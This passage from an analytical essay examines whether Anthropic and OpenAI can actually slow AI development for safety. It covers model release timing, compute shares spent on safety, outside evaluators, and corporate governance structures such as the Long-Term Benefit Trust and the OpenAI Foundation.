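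Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days after that. OpenAI also released a new model on 22 September. In late October, thezvi thought Opus 5.5 had clearly made Anthropic's products the best available, after a quarter when the company had struggled against OpenAI. Anthropic therefore had a strong commercial reason to release it. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released another flagship model.

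These releases don't prove that Amodei was insincere. Anthropic had probably finished most of the work on Opus 5.5 before he published the essay, and slowing down doesn't mean stopping. If current models carry little risk, as Hubinger believes, holding one back might achieve nothing. But a slowdown should eventually lead to longer gaps between flagship models or plans for less computing power. By late November neither had appeared, and Anthropic had signed contracts for more computing power since September.

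Admitting evaluators is a concrete step, and METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic produced information that outsiders could not have obtained otherwise. But the developer still decides whether to release a model. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal agency that tests AI models developers submit voluntarily, told the Associated Press that the companies were not asking that agency for more oversight. They were drawing up their own auditing standards instead.

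### How much computing power goes to safety

In September 2026, Anthropic said about 6% of the computing power for its AI research had gone to safety work during a sample week in July. If the same share applied to all of the estimated $5.93 billion of computing the company used for training, research and internal work in the first half of the year, about $360 million went to safety, or 2.2% of Anthropic's revenue of about $16.3 billion.

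The 6% figure covers only one week, which is a small sample, and it leaves out salaries. Some safety research needs many skilled people but little computing power, so 6% of the computing could support more than 6% of the research effort. The figure also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, whereas studying how a much more advanced system might deceive people earns nothing in the short term. If much of the 6% went to the first kind of work, a purely commercial company would have paid for much of it anyway.

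Anthropic could have afforded a higher share. Raising it to 25% would have moved about $1.1 billion from other research over the six months, equal to 7% of revenue. The main drawback for Anthropic would have been slower progress on the new models it needs to keep its customers. More computing might not improve safety much if good ideas are scarcer than chips. In Gan's race model, a similar increase removes less than a third of the risk.

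### Company structures meant to resist profit

Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted unusual legal structures so that their managers can put other aims ahead of shareholders' returns. These structures differ in what they can force a company to do.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against other interests. If they delayed a profitable model because they thought it dangerous, shareholders would find it hard to win a lawsuit against them. But it is also hard to force directors to be cautious through the courts. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance, and in a listed company they need a minimum stake of up to $2 million. No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI developer's directors gave too little weight to the risk of catastrophe.

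The Long-Term Benefit Trust has more power, because it elects four of the seven directors and can remove them. Those four could outvote the other three to dismiss the chief executive or stop a release. The trustees cannot order a pause themselves, and they would need to learn of a danger in time to act. thezvi considers the trust a good governance body but not one designed for AI safety, and reports that the founders and employees together can overrule it. As far as is publicly known, the trust has never removed a director over safety, so it is unclear whether the trustees would do so against the founders' wishes.

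According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's own safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's industry has long experience of testing dangerous products before selling them, but neither man is an AI researcher. Because the trust elects most of the board, Nasdaq's rules also exempt Anthropic from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee.

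The founders' special share protects them from shareholders who want higher profits. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* says that any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the share's 50.1% of the votes. They can reject shareholders' proposals and make an unwelcome takeover harder, but they cannot use the share to elect the trust's four directors. Once most founders have left and the share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups, with each director serving three years. A hostile buyer would then normally need at least two annual elections to replace a majority of the board.

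Protection from shareholders can also work against safety. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and activist shareholders tried for years to raise concerns about children's safety at annual meetings. Meta resisted them, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle the matter, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Shareholders who wanted more caution at Anthropic could not outvote its founders either. The founders may have better intentions, but their control makes safety depend on their judgment.

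None of these arrangements protects Anthropic from its customers, suppliers or rivals, but it did have enough money for a temporary pause. The Tech Portal reports that on 30 September, before the share sale, it held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, almost twice the $69.8 billion in purchase and lease commitments due within twelve months. In a six-month pause, the company would have lost customers and perhaps its market position, but it would probably not have gone bankrupt.

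OpenAI is the only developer whose governance structure has been seriously tested in public. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this, but nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left. The dispute was about trust in Altman rather than a particular dangerous model, so it doesn't show what would happen if a board stopped a release.

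OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the directors of the for-profit company, which became a public benefit corporation. Those directors must consider only the company's mission when deciding safety and security questions, and a safety committee at the foundation can require them to hold back a model. On paper, this is stronger than Anthropic's duty to balance several interests. It is not publicly known whether the committee or OpenAI's managers decided on the pauses of 2026. If most employees sided with the chief executive and threatened to leave, as they did in 2023, the foundation would face the same difficulty as the board did then. Anthropic's employees might not need to threaten to leave, since they can join the founders in overruling the trust.
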